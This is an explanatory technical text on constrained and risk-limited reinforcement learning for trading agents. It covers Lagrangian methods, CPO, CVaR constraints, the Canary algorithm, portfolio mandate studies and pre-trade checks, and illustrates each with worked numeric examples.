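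After 250 days of the example strategy, there is a 29% chance that the $400,000 loss has not yet occurred. If the other results have occurred in their usual proportions, the agent will estimate a CVaR of about $36,500 instead of the true $137,500. Its Cantelli bound will also be too low, at about $42,700, because the missing $400,000 loss accounts for most of the true variance. That bound is even below the $50,000 losses already in the agent's data. By its own estimates, the agent could satisfy a $100,000 limit under either formula and still be exposed to a $400,000 loss.

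## Constrained policy optimization

To stay within a limit on expected cost, an agent has to increase its reward and control its cost at the same time, using only estimates of both. It can penalize cost and keep adjusting the penalty, as in the Lagrangian method, or it can accept only policy changes that appear to keep cost within the limit, as in constrained policy optimization. Both approaches start from the constrained Markov decision process. Below, J_R is a policy's expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost, and ℓ is the limit on that cost.

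### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method combines reward and cost into one quantity,

L = J_R − λ(J_C − ℓ),

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The agent alternates between two updates:

1. It changes its policy to increase L while holding λ fixed. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc at each step.
2. It adds η(J_C − ℓ) to λ, where η is a step size, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative.

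The penalty multiplier therefore rises while the agent is above the limit and falls while it is below. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) adds a *critic*, a learned estimate of future penalized reward that makes the policy updates less noisy. The critic updates fastest and the multiplier slowest, so the policy has nearly adjusted to each value of the multiplier before that value changes again.

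### Why cost overshoots the limit

In an earlier example, trading at a fraction q of full size earned 4,300q − 2,150q² dollars a day and had a cost of 2,750q dollars, which was limited to $1,100. The best policy within the limit was q = 0.4, and a multiplier λ of 0.938 led the agent to it. Suppose the agent starts with q = 0 and λ = 0 and can measure its expected cost exactly. At each update, it moves q a tenth of the way toward the best value for the current λ. It then raises or lowers λ by 0.01 for every $100 that its cost is above or below the limit.

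The multiplier λ stays at zero until the cost passes $1,100 at the fifth update. The cost keeps rising because λ is still far too low, and it peaks at about $1,880 at the 14th update. The cost doesn't fall below the limit until the 30th update. By then λ is about 1.19, which is too high, so the cost drops to about $890 before rising again. The swings shrink, and the agent eventually settles at the limit.

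If the agent trades for 20 days between updates, its cost stays above the limit for about 500 trading days, or two years, before first coming back down. The expected excess over that time is about $238,000.

Changing λ more slowly stops the oscillation but increases the total excess, because λ starts at zero and can rise only while the cost is above the limit. At 0.01 per $100, the net excess has to reach about $188,000 before λ can settle at 0.938. A tenth of that rate stops the oscillation, but the net excess then reaches about $1.9 million.

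### What convergence guarantees

Tessler and colleagues prove that their method converges, with probability one, to a policy that satisfies the limit. The proof requires the step sizes to shrink at suitable rates, with the multiplier's step size becoming negligible relative to the policy's. It also assumes that a policy already satisfies the limit if no small change to it would reduce the limited quantity. This assumption is plausible for a trader who can always stop trading, but it may not hold for one who must sell 10,000 shares by the close.

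The theorem does not cover losses before convergence. The agent in the example does converge, but only after two years above its limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that the Lagrangian approach converges to the optimal policy given infinite data. Even so, the policy in use may never settle. In the version of the example without price impact, the agent trades at full size when λ is below 0.782 and not at all when it is above. If the agent adjusts fully to each new λ, it switches back and forth between the two. Its average cost over many updates can approach $1,100 a day, but every policy it uses costs either $2,750 a day or nothing.

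Tessler and colleagues tested their adaptive method on six simulated robots, with a 25% limit on average motor torque. Final average torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7%, slightly exceeding the limit on three robots. They also tried fixed penalties. A penalty weight of 0.1 met the limit on four robots, but on one of those the reward fell to about zero, compared with 1,547 for the adaptive method. The adaptive method did badly on a walking robot, where an agent with no penalty stayed within the limit and earned more than five times as much reward.

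### How constrained policy optimization works

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) introduces CPO, a method that aims to keep every policy within the limit during learning, not just the final one. CPO starts from a policy that satisfies the limit and makes small changes, using data from the current policy to estimate how each change would affect the constrained quantity.

These estimates use the *advantage* of an action, which is the expected total reward after taking it minus the expected total reward of following the current policy from the same state. The *cost advantage* is the same difference for cost, so a positive value is bad. If a trader's policy has an expected cost of $1,000 over the rest of the day, and buying another 2,000 shares now would raise this to $1,100, the purchase has a cost advantage of $100.

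The cost of a new policy differs from that of the old one by exactly

J_C(new) − J_C(old) = E[A_C]/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and E[A_C] is the average cost advantage, under the old policy, of the new policy's actions. The average covers the states that the new policy would visit. The agent has no data on those, so CPO substitutes the states that the old policy visited. The result is the *surrogate cost*, and CPO calculates a surrogate reward in the same way.

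CPO uses importance weighting to estimate how the new policy would act in those states. It weights each recorded action by one probability ratio instead of a product of ratios for the whole day. This avoids the extreme weights that long products can produce, but it does not account for the different states the new policy may lead to, such as holding far more shares by noon.

CPO limits this error with a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one that data from the current one can be used to predict their performance. It measures closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action, and requires the average over the states visited to be at most δ. With δ = 0.01, a policy that places a large order 10% of the time in every state could change that rate to anywhere between about 6% and 14.5% in one update.

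Each update therefore maximizes the surrogate reward while keeping the surrogate cost within ℓ and the average divergence within δ. Solving this exactly is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters. For a small change x in the parameters, CPO treats reward and cost as linear and the divergence as quadratic:

maximize gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g and b are the gradients of the surrogate reward and cost, c is the current cost minus the limit, and H measures how parameter changes affect the action probabilities.

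When a solution exists, it is proportional to H⁻¹(g − νb). Here ν weights cost against reward, as λ does, but CPO recalculates it from scratch at every update instead of adjusting it gradually. Suppose a policy has two independent parameters, position size and how long to wait for a good price. Increasing position size raises both profit and cost, while waiting longer raises only profit. An agent already at its cost limit will keep its position size the same and wait longer.

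Because the approximations can be wrong, CPO checks each proposed policy against the recorded data before using it. If the surrogate cost or the divergence is too high, CPO shortens the step and checks again. This *line search* needs no new trades, but it can detect only errors that show up in the recorded data.

The agent can still end up above the limit. If no policy in the trust region appears to satisfy the limit, CPO takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and reduces the estimated cost as much as possible. Suppose the cost is $1,500 against a limit of $1,100, and one update can lower it by at most $150. The agent needs two recovery steps, to $1,350 and then $1,200, before an ordinary update can bring it back to the limit. It keeps trading above the limit until then, so a firm that cannot accept this has to stop the agent by other means.

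### How much excess the bound allows

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one update can go wrong. If the agent solves the update exactly, without the linear and quadratic approximations, the cost of the new policy satisfies

J_C(new) ≤ ℓ + m · √(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)²,

where m is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying m is about 1,400. An expected cost advantage of $100 therefore allows an excess of $140,000. At γ = 0.995, which Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, the factor is about 5,600.

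The bound describes a worst case in which the change in policy leads the agent into exactly the states where the new actions cost most. It is also looser than necessary. Part of the proof limits the total change in how often the agent visits each state, and with these values of δ and γ that limit is 14. The total cannot exceed 2, because each policy's visit frequencies add up to 1. Using 2 instead reduces the maximum excess from $140,000 to $20,000.

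A smaller trust region tightens the bound, but cutting the factor from 1,400 to 10 requires a δ about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would guarantee the limit exactly if the agent had perfect estimates, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

A trust region that limits only the average divergence can allow large policy changes in rare states. A market condition that accounts for 0.1% of visits could have a divergence of 10 and add only 0.01 to the average. The agent's behaviour in a crash could therefore change almost completely in a single update.

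The bound also leaves out estimation error. In the trading example, the policy with q = 0.4 costs exactly $1,100 a day on average, but its losses are so uneven that an estimate from 250 days has a standard error of about $730, which is too large to determine whether the policy is within the limit. Achiam and colleagues used at least 50,000 simulated steps per update. That many steps would take about two and a half years at one trading decision every five minutes, and about 200 years at one a day.

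### CPO in simulated robots

In the original experiments, simulated robots either ran in a circle while staying inside a narrow zone or collected apples while avoiding bombs. The robots were a point moving on a plane, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region, and with unconstrained trust region policy optimization (TRPO).

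CPO kept the average cost close to the limit throughout training in all five tasks, with mostly small approximation errors. The Lagrangian method usually satisfied the limit by the end of training but not consistently before then. In one task, the ant stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. A trading agent could have the same problem if it discovered a profitable but risky strategy after a long quiet period.

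Starting with a very high multiplier kept the moving point within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to set. The ant incurred very high constraint costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues also gave CPO a safety margin by increasing the cost by the predicted probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. CPO nearly satisfied the cost limit without this margin, and adding it removed almost all of the remaining excess.

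These results are averages over 5 or 10 training runs per task, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit by more. The costs were also much easier to estimate than trading losses. In the circle tasks, for example, the robot incurred a cost of 1 for each step outside the zone, so no single step could have a cost hundreds of times the average.

### What later methods changed

In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) describes returning to the Lagrangian method after seeing the limits of CPO on a new benchmark, Safety Gym. An ordinary multiplier depends only on the accumulated excess cost. Achiam adjusts it with *PID control*, a standard engineering technique that also takes into account the current excess and how fast the cost is changing. He reports that this is much more stable on the benchmark's tasks.

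In the trading example, suppose λ also includes 0.1 for every $100 by which the cost currently exceeds the limit. The cost then peaks at about $1,560 instead of $1,880. The net excess still has to reach $188,000, because the extra term is zero at the limit, where the accumulated part alone must equal 0.938. But the cost oscillates less, so the agent can safely raise the accumulated part faster, which reduces the net excess.

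*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) introduces Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), which changes the distance that defines the trust region so that policies count as further away when they approach the cost limit. In the idealized version, every trust region around a safe policy contains only safe policies. If the distance includes a logarithmic barrier with a weight of 1, and the trust region's radius δ is 0.01, one update can use up at most about 13% of the room left below the limit. For example, if the current cost is $900 and the limit is $1,100, the next policy's cost could be at most about $927.

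In practice, C-TRPO has to estimate costs and approximate the distance, so it can still exceed the cost limit. *CSPO* (2026) explains that C-TRPO then switches to a step that minimizes cost within an ordinary trust region. *Embedding Safety into RL* reports that C-TRPO achieves competitive rewards with smaller violations than common alternatives.

Other methods penalize the agent before it reaches the cost limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier that acts like a multiplier of 1/(τu), where u is the room left under the limit and τ is a constant that also caps the multiplier. With costs in thousands of dollars and τ = 10, the multiplier is 0.2 when the agent has $500 of room, 1 at $100, and 10 at $10 or less.

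With this barrier, the agent in the trading example would settle at a cost of about $1,000, $100 below the limit, and give up about $97 a day in profit. With a larger τ, it would give up less profit but have less room for estimation errors. Yang and colleagues report markedly fewer violations in their experiments. However, the penalty is finite, so a large enough profit could still lead the agent to exceed the limit.

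In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) give the agent a small reward for keeping cost below the limit, and this reward turns smoothly into a penalty above the limit. The reward levels off as cost falls because otherwise an agent could do well by avoiding the task altogether, which for a trader would mean never trading. The method is guaranteed to reach the right solution only if the penalty's weight is at least as large as the correct multiplier, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Their comparisons used simulated robots with speed limits.

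All these methods limit expected cost, so they can permit rare large losses. Tangri and Calliess adapt CPO to limit extreme losses instead.

### Constraints in portfolio studies

Portfolio studies often handle losses with penalties. *FR-LUX* (2025) subtracts penalties for CVaR and drawdown from its objective. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) penalizes its agent in proportion to the square of its drawdown. With the weights given in the paper, the penalty for one day at a 10% drawdown cancels the reward from a gain of ten times the starting capital. The penalty still does not set a maximum drawdown, and the paper states that its method is not Lagrangian constrained optimization.

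Other studies constrain the agent's positions. In *Continuous-time optimal investment with portfolio constraints*, the agent draws its random positions from a normal distribution truncated at the permitted bounds. Every position it tries is therefore allowed, even during learning, but can still lose money.

Li, Ke and Cao (2026), in *Beyond ESG Scores*, applied both Lagrangian methods and CPO to portfolios of 30 large US stocks. Their constraints limit environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks, such as buying into a company during a controversy. Drawdown enters only as a penalty in the reward. They trained the agents on 2021–2022 data, chose settings on 2023 data and tested on 2024 data. For each method, they reported the highest ratio of ESG cost to budget on any test day:

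| Method | Return in 2024 | Highest cost as a multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no cost constraint | 24.13% | 2.36 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 31.34% | 1.84 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 31.27% | 1.81 |
| CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 31.04% | 1.80 |
| TRPO, no cost constraint | 23.53% | 1.97 |
| CPO | 23.89% | 1.97 |

Every method went at least 80% over a budget on its worst day. This doesn't prove that any of them broke its constraint, because the budgets apply to average costs. But CPO did no better than TRPO by this measure, and a fixed penalty did almost as well as the Lagrangian multiplier. Li and colleagues also developed versions of these methods that use their own estimates of ESG costs, and the best of those had a ratio of 1.74. The ratios come from testing finished policies, so they don't show how often the agents exceeded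 their budgets during training.

A limit on average cost is a poor fit for an investment mandate because a fund has to satisfy the mandate every day. Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Internalizing Investment Mandates* that limits on expected cost let an agent offset violations with higher returns. They identify *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning With Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier for Portfolio Optimization* (Enkhsaikhan and Jo, 2025) as the closest use of constrained reinforcement learning to their own problem.

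The mandate sets minimum and maximum shares for stocks and bonds and a minimum share for commodities, all of which change between rising, falling and crisis markets. It also limits how concentrated the portfolio can be. During training, the agent samples eight possible portfolios in each state, estimates how likely its policy is to satisfy the mandate, and adjusts the policy to raise that probability. This doesn't require a market model because the agent can check the rules directly from the portfolio weights.

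Yıldız and colleagues trained the agents on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested them from 2021 to May 2026. Their agent broke the mandate on 4.8% of test days, compared with 33.4% for an agent with a penalty in its reward and more than 96% for unconstrained agents. During crises, it broke the mandate on about 25% of days. A simple rule that adjusted an equally weighted portfolio to fit the current limits never broke the mandate and returned 58.1%, compared with 39.8% for the learned policy.

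The mandate limits holdings, so an agent can obey it and still lose heavily. The learned policy had a maximum drawdown of about 25%, close to the 25.4% of a fund that held the S&P 500. The 4.8% violation rate applies only when the trained policy takes its average action. Yıldız and colleagues note that the policy breaks the mandate more often when it samples actions at random, as it does while learning.

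## Policy optimization under limits on extreme losses

Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2024) point out in *CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that satisfying a limit in expectation can leave a high probability of exceeding it. For example, a policy that costs $600 on half its days and $1,600 on the other half meets an average-cost limit of $1,100 but exceeds that amount half the time. Rare losses make this problem worse because ordinary days can offset them in the average, as in the earlier example strategy, which gains $5,000 on 98% of days, loses $50,000 on 1.5% and loses $400,000 on 0.5%.

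### Why rare losses are hard to learn from

The direct remedy is to give each episode a cost of 1 if its total loss exceeds the limit ℓ and 0 otherwise, and to keep the average cost below ε. This is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, so CPO can handle it.

This approach gives the agent very little data about breaches. With ε = 0.02, a policy right at the allowed breach rate produces about two breaches in a batch of 100 episodes, and 13% of batches contain none. The agent also learns nothing from near misses, so it has to breach the limit before it can learn to avoid doing so. If ℓ is $100,000, a loss of $99,000 counts the same as a profit.

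CVaR, the average loss in the worst fraction ε of outcomes, accounts for the size of losses, but estimates of it still depend on a few episodes. The example strategy has a CVaR of $137,500 at ε = 0.02. Suppose the agent estimates it from a batch of 100 days, using the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with η fixed at $50,000. If the batch contains no $400,000 loss, which happens 61% of the time, the estimate is $50,000. With one such loss it is $225,000, and with two it is $400,000. An agent with a CVaR limit of $100,000 would therefore classify this strategy as safe in most batches.

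### Gradient methods for VaR and CVaR

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, extend the Lagrangian method to limits on VaR and CVaR. For CVaR, the agent looks for a policy that maximizes

J_R − λ(η + E[(C − η)⁺]/ε − ℓ),

where J_R is the expected reward, C is the episode's total loss and λ is the multiplier. After each batch, it makes three adjustments:

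1. It raises η if more than a fraction ε of the episodes lost more than η, and lowers η if fewer did. This moves η toward the VaR.
2. It changes the policy to make actions from high-reward episodes more likely. In episodes that lost more than η, it also makes the actions less likely, in proportion to λ(C − η)/ε.
3. It raises λ if the estimated CVaR is above ℓ, and lowers λ otherwise.

Dividing by ε = 0.02 multiplies the excess loss in each tail episode by 50, so one bad day can dominate an update. That update makes every action taken that day less likely, including harmless ones.

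Chow and colleagues also develop versions with a critic, which add to the state a running balance that starts at η and falls with each loss. Ignoring discounting, an agent that starts with a balance of $50,000 and loses $90,000 ends at −$40,000 and receives a final penalty of λ × 40,000/0.02, or 2,000,000λ. The critic learns to predict that penalty from the balance earlier in the day, so the agent can become more cautious before its balance falls below zero.

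These methods converge with probability one to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change would improve. The proof requires episodes of bounded length, a finite number of states and actions, and at least one policy strictly within the limit. It also requires η to adjust fastest and λ slowest. As with the Lagrangian method for average cost, the theorem does not bound breaches during training. Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and on personalized advertising. In the advertising test, they report that worst-case revenue stayed above the company's target.

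### Trust regions with a CVaR limit

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) checks the estimated cost of a new policy before using it, and later methods do the same with conditional value at risk (CVaR). *TRC* (2023) derives an upper bound on CVaR for policies in the trust region, using the mean cost and the mean squared cost. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023) develops a version that can learn from data collected under other policies.

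The mean and the mean square determine CVaR only if the shape of the distribution is known, and the usual assumption is that it is normal. For the example strategy, a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance has a CVaR of about $68,700, half the true figure. Under this assumption, the strategy would appear to meet a $100,000 limit that it actually exceeds.

Zhang and colleagues' method, CVaR-CPO, avoids this assumption with a *distributional critic*, which estimates the whole distribution of future cost instead of only its average. A $400,000 loss last month can still affect today's estimate because the critic can retain information from earlier batches, but it cannot learn the size of a loss that has never occurred.

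*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies extreme value theory to policy optimization. This branch of statistics uses the largest observations to estimate the probability of even larger ones. The paper reports fewer constraint violations. The extrapolation works if large losses follow the pattern of smaller ones, but losses from the sudden failure of a broker or exchange may not.

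### Canary

Tangri and Calliess take a different approach with an algorithm called Canary, which learns from the mean and variance of all episodes instead of from the tail alone. It uses Cantelli's inequality to turn a VaR limit into two conditions:

B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² ≤ 0 and μ ≤ ℓ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of an episode's total loss. Any policy that satisfies both has at most a probability ε of losing more than ℓ, whatever the distribution of its losses. The second condition is necessary because the first squares the distance from the limit. A policy that lost exactly $1 million every day would have no variance, so it would satisfy the first condition under a $250,000 limit.

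To control variance, Canary needs the mean squared loss of each new policy. Because its state includes the loss so far, yₜ, Canary can write the square of an episode's total as a sum of costs for each step. Without discounting,

C² = Σ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ),

where cₜ is the loss at step t. The term in parentheses is the *augmented cost*. A second cost critic learns to predict it, and Canary can then estimate the effect of a policy change on the mean squared loss just as CPO does for ordinary cost. The squared mean, μ², cannot be written this way. Canary instead estimates the new policy's mean loss and squares the estimate.

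After each batch, Canary calculates which conditions it can meet within the trust region and chooses one of three updates:

1. If it can meet both conditions, it maximizes reward while meeting them.
2. If it can keep μ within ℓ but cannot bring B down to zero, it ignores reward and reduces B as far as possible while keeping μ within ℓ.
3. If it cannot bring μ within ℓ, it reduces μ as far as possible.

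The last two updates serve the same purpose as CPO's recovery step and, like it, can leave the agent outside its limit for several batches.

### The worst-case bound

Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case guarantee to the first of these updates. If the current policy's average loss is μ, then B for the next policy is at most

K · [(1/ε − 1)α₂ + 2ℓα₁ + (2α₁/ε)(|μ| + α₁/(1 − γ))], with K = √(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)².

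Here δ is the size of the trust region and γ is the discount factor for costs. α₁ and α₂ are the new policy's largest absolute expected advantages for the cost and the augmented cost. The new policy's average loss is also at most ℓ + Kα₁.

The bound is even looser than CPO's because it divides by ε. Suppose δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.02, ℓ = $100,000 and α₁ = $100. The last term in the bound, which contains α₁², alone allows B to reach 1.4 × 10¹¹ squared dollars. For a new policy with an average loss of zero, Cantelli's inequality would then guarantee only that the chance of a breach is at most 23%, instead of 2%.

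Tangri and Calliess did not discount costs in their experiments. With γ = 1 the bound is infinite, so it guarantees nothing about the policies they tested. The bound also doesn't account for errors in estimating the advantages, the mean and the variance.

### How noisy the estimates are

The case for Canary therefore rests more on the noise in its estimates. Tangri and Calliess measure this noise by *relative variance*, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the quantity it estimates. With N episodes, and leaving out constant factors, the relative variance is

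- 1/(pN) for breach counting,
- 1/(εN) for CVaR,
- 1/(fN) for the Cantelli condition,

where p is the policy's actual chance of a breach and f is the share of episodes with any cost. These rates apply both to the value of the constraint and to its policy gradient.

With 100 episodes, p = ε = 0.02 and a cost in every episode, breach counting and CVaR each have about two useful episodes, while the Cantelli condition has 100. If a firm tightens ε to 0.002, only about one batch in five contains a useful episode for CVaR, but the Cantelli condition still has 100. Breach counting becomes noisier as the policy becomes safer. In measurements from one of the simulated tasks, the relative variances for breach counting and CVaR grew as ε shrank, while Canary's stayed flat.

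Canary has this advantage only if the cost signal is dense, meaning that f is larger than ε. If only losses count as costs in the example strategy, 2% of days have a cost, so at ε = 0.02 Canary would have no more useful days than a CVaR method. Counting gains as negative costs raises f to 1, but the $400,000 losses remain just as rare.

Canary's noise can still be large, even though it does not grow as ε shrinks. The proof of that result assumes that squared losses are not too uneven among the episodes that have a cost. In the example, the 0.5% of days with the largest loss account for 93% of the mean squared loss. With 100 days of data, the standard error of the mean squared loss is 131% of its true value, compared with 141% for the average excess in the CVaR formula, so Canary is barely better. Canary would suit trading fees and slippage, which occur on almost every order, better than rare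 crashes.

### Tests in simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary in three simulated environments, none of which was a market. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot tries to run fast without using too much energy. In PointGoal, an agent moves toward a target while avoiding hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid and incurs a cost on each icy square. The researchers trained each method 30 times per environment with ε = 0.02, and counted a run as safe if its average breach rate over the second half of training was at most 2%. The CPO agent used breach counting.

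| Environment | Method | Breach rate | Safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.002 | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 0.030 | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 0.038 | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 0.011 | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 0.060 | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 0.015 | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 0.016 | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 0.041 | 7% | 0.96 |
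| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 0.020 | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest breach rate in every environment, but also the lowest reward of these three methods. On EcoAnt, its reward was about 6% of the 1,321 that PPO earned with no safety limit. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had the same share of safe runs as Canary and a higher reward, though the difference in reward was within the margin of error.

Tangri and Calliess tuned settings by search only for CPPO, a Lagrangian method with a CVaR limit. On IcyLake, all 12 settings led to breach rates between 32% and 37%, about the same as PPO's, and raising the multiplier to its maximum made no difference. The tail provided too little information for the penalty to change the policy.

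On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run settled with B above zero, so none met the Cantelli condition, which is Canary's own constraint. Most still met the VaR limit because Cantelli's inequality allows for a much worse distribution than the actual one. That margin might not exist in a market with heavier tails.

Assuming normally distributed costs would have been far less safe. The normal approximation understated the breach rate by a factor of about 30,000 on PointGoal and up to a million on EcoAnt, the robot task mentioned earlier.

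The safe-run figures leave out the first half of training, when an agent has learned the least. In a separate IcyLake test with a looser limit, the breach rate typically took about 20,000 steps to fall from 30% to 10%. At one decision every five minutes, that is about a year of trading. An earlier version of the paper claimed zero violations during training wherever the limit was achievable, but its IcyLake results came from only five runs. The later results, from 30 runs, do not support such a strong claim for the current algorithm.

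### Reward volatility in trading

An older line of work tested risk-averse trust regions on financial problems, though it controlled ordinary variation instead of extreme losses. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, define *reward volatility* as

ν² = E[(r − J)²],

where r is the reward at one step and J is its average. The expectation covers the states and actions that the policy produces, with later steps discounted. The agent maximizes J − λν², so a larger λ makes it more averse to volatility.

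This measure captures swings that cancel out by the end of an episode. If a strategy loses $10,000 every morning and regains it every afternoon, its total return has no variance, but the square root of its reward volatility is $10,000. Banks that monitor positions daily care about such swings. Bisi and colleagues also prove that the variance of the total discounted return is at most ν²/(1 − γ)², so reducing the reward volatility ν² lowers this bound. The bound is loose, however. With γ = 0.99 and independent rewards, it allows a standard deviation about 14 times the actual one.

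The main benefit is that the squared deviation at each step behaves like an ordinary cost, so the agent can estimate its advantage function and use the same trust-region theory as TRPO. With exact calculations, the objective J − λν² never falls from one update to the next. This holds even though a new policy also changes the average J, because measuring deviations from the old average can only overstate the new volatility. The resulting algorithm, Trust Region Volatility Optimization (TRVO), uses TRPO's approximations in practice, so it formally loses this guarantee.

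Even the exact guarantee does not limit risk. Suppose λ is 0.000002 per dollar, and a policy earns $2,000 a day with a standard deviation of $20,000. Its score is 2,000 − 0.000002 × 20,000² = 1,200. A policy that earns $4,000 a day with a standard deviation of $35,000 scores 1,550, so it counts as an improvement even though it is much riskier.

Bisi and colleagues ran two market tests. The first used a simulated portfolio with a liquid asset and an illiquid one that could default. A simpler policy-gradient version of their method reduced the variance of returns about as much as an earlier mean-variance method, and reduced reward volatility more. In the second, an agent traded the S&P 500 index in 50-day episodes, using daily prices from the 1980s to 2019. It could buy the index, sell it short or stay out, and paid a fee whenever it changed position. TRVO achieved better returns for a given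 volatility than TRPO with a risk-averse transformation of the reward. This version of TRPO became unstable at high levels of risk aversion.

These comparisons show the trade-off between return and volatility, not the losses the agents made while learning. Bisi and colleagues left live testing, on data that differ from the training data, to future work.

### CVaR penalties in portfolio training

More recent portfolio studies include tail risk in the reward. *FR-LUX*, for example, penalizes CVaR or drawdown. Its CVaR setting ranges from the worst 10% of losses to the worst 2.5%. With the CVaR penalty, it alternates between updating η and updating the policy, much as Chow and colleagues do, but it does not adjust the penalty's weight to enforce a limit.

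*FR-LUX* also gives equal weight to four market conditions, defined by high or low volatility and high or low liquidity, so that calm markets do not dominate training. A further penalty discourages updates that change the agent's trades too much, because a small change in a policy's parameters can cause a large and expensive change in its orders. The paper proves a limit on how much an update can reduce total reward after costs and risk penalties, but this does not limit the CVaR itself.

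The experiments combined the four market conditions with five levels of trading cost, from zero to 0.5%, and trained three agents for each combination. *FR-LUX* had the highest average Sharpe ratio in all 20 combinations. Three agents are too few to show how often training produces an unusually risky policy. The evaluation covers Sharpe ratios, maximum drawdown and turnover, but not losses during training.

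Gelissen and Yuan's 2026 portfolio study, which also penalizes its agent for CVaR in each period, likewise bases its comparison on a test period after training. Losses during training involved no real money in either study, because the agents learned from historical or simulated returns. But a firm that wanted to keep training such an agent with real money would need to know how often, and by how much, the intermediate policies exceeded its loss limit. Neither comparison includes those figures.

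## Checks that block an order before it is sent

A firm can let its agent propose any order and have a check change or refuse those outside the firm's limits before they reach the exchange. The firm then doesn't have to trust every policy the agent tries, because a cap on order size holds from the first day of training. Constrained policy optimization limits only average cost, and the agent can exceed even that limit while it learns.

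### Masks and projections

When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the simplest check is an *action mask*, which sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose a seller's policy orders 0, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 shares with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%, and the firm allows at most 2,000 shares per order. With the mask, the first three probabilities become about 22%, 44% and 33%.

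When the actions are continuous, such as dollar amounts in several stocks, the check can replace a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. This is called *projection*. The check solves

minimize (a − p)ᵀH(a − p) over all allowed actions a,

where p is the agent's proposal and the matrix H determines how much a change in each holding counts. Suppose the agent proposes holding $30 of stock A and $20 of stock B. The firm assumes that A can fall 5% and B 10% in one step, and it allows a worst-case loss of $2. The proposal could lose $3.50. If H gives both stocks equal weight, the nearest allowed portfolio is $24 of A and $8 of B. The projection cuts B by twice as much as A because each dollar in B uses up twice as much of the loss allowance.

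A check can read an order's size directly from the order, but to enforce a loss limit, it also needs an assumption about how far prices can move before the agent can trade again.

### A barrier for drawdown

Control engineers use a *control barrier function*, written h, which is zero or positive whenever the system is in a safe state. The check allows an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state),

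where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining room that one step may use up. If h starts at zero or above and the prediction of the next state is right, h can never become negative. For a drawdown limit, h is the limit minus the current drawdown, the portfolio's fall from its peak.

Suppose a portfolio is worth 92 after a peak of 100. A 10% drawdown limit sets the floor at 90. With α = 1, the portfolio may lose all of the remaining 2 in the next step. If the firm assumes no asset can fall more than 5% in one step, the agent can invest at most 2/0.05 = 40, or 43.5% of the portfolio. This is Hsieh's cushion rule, described earlier, with a cushion of 2.

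Now suppose bad news arrives overnight and prices open 12% lower. The agent has no chance to sell in between, so its holding of 40 loses 4.8. The portfolio falls to 87.2, a drawdown of 12.8%. The guarantee is only as good as the assumed worst move:

| Assumed worst fall in one step | Most the agent can invest, without borrowing | Portfolio after a 12% gap | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92 (100%) | 81.0 | 19.0% |
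| 5% | 40 (43.5%) | 87.2 | 12.8% |
| 12% | 16.7 (18.1%) | 90.0 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 10 (10.9%) | 90.8 | 9.2% |

A smaller α provides a second margin. With α = 0.1, one step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining room, so the agent can invest only 4, and a 12% gap leaves the portfolio at 91.5. In general, a single step can breach the limit only if prices fall by more than 1/α times the assumed amount. The drawback is that, with α = 0.1, the agent has less than 5% of its money invested.

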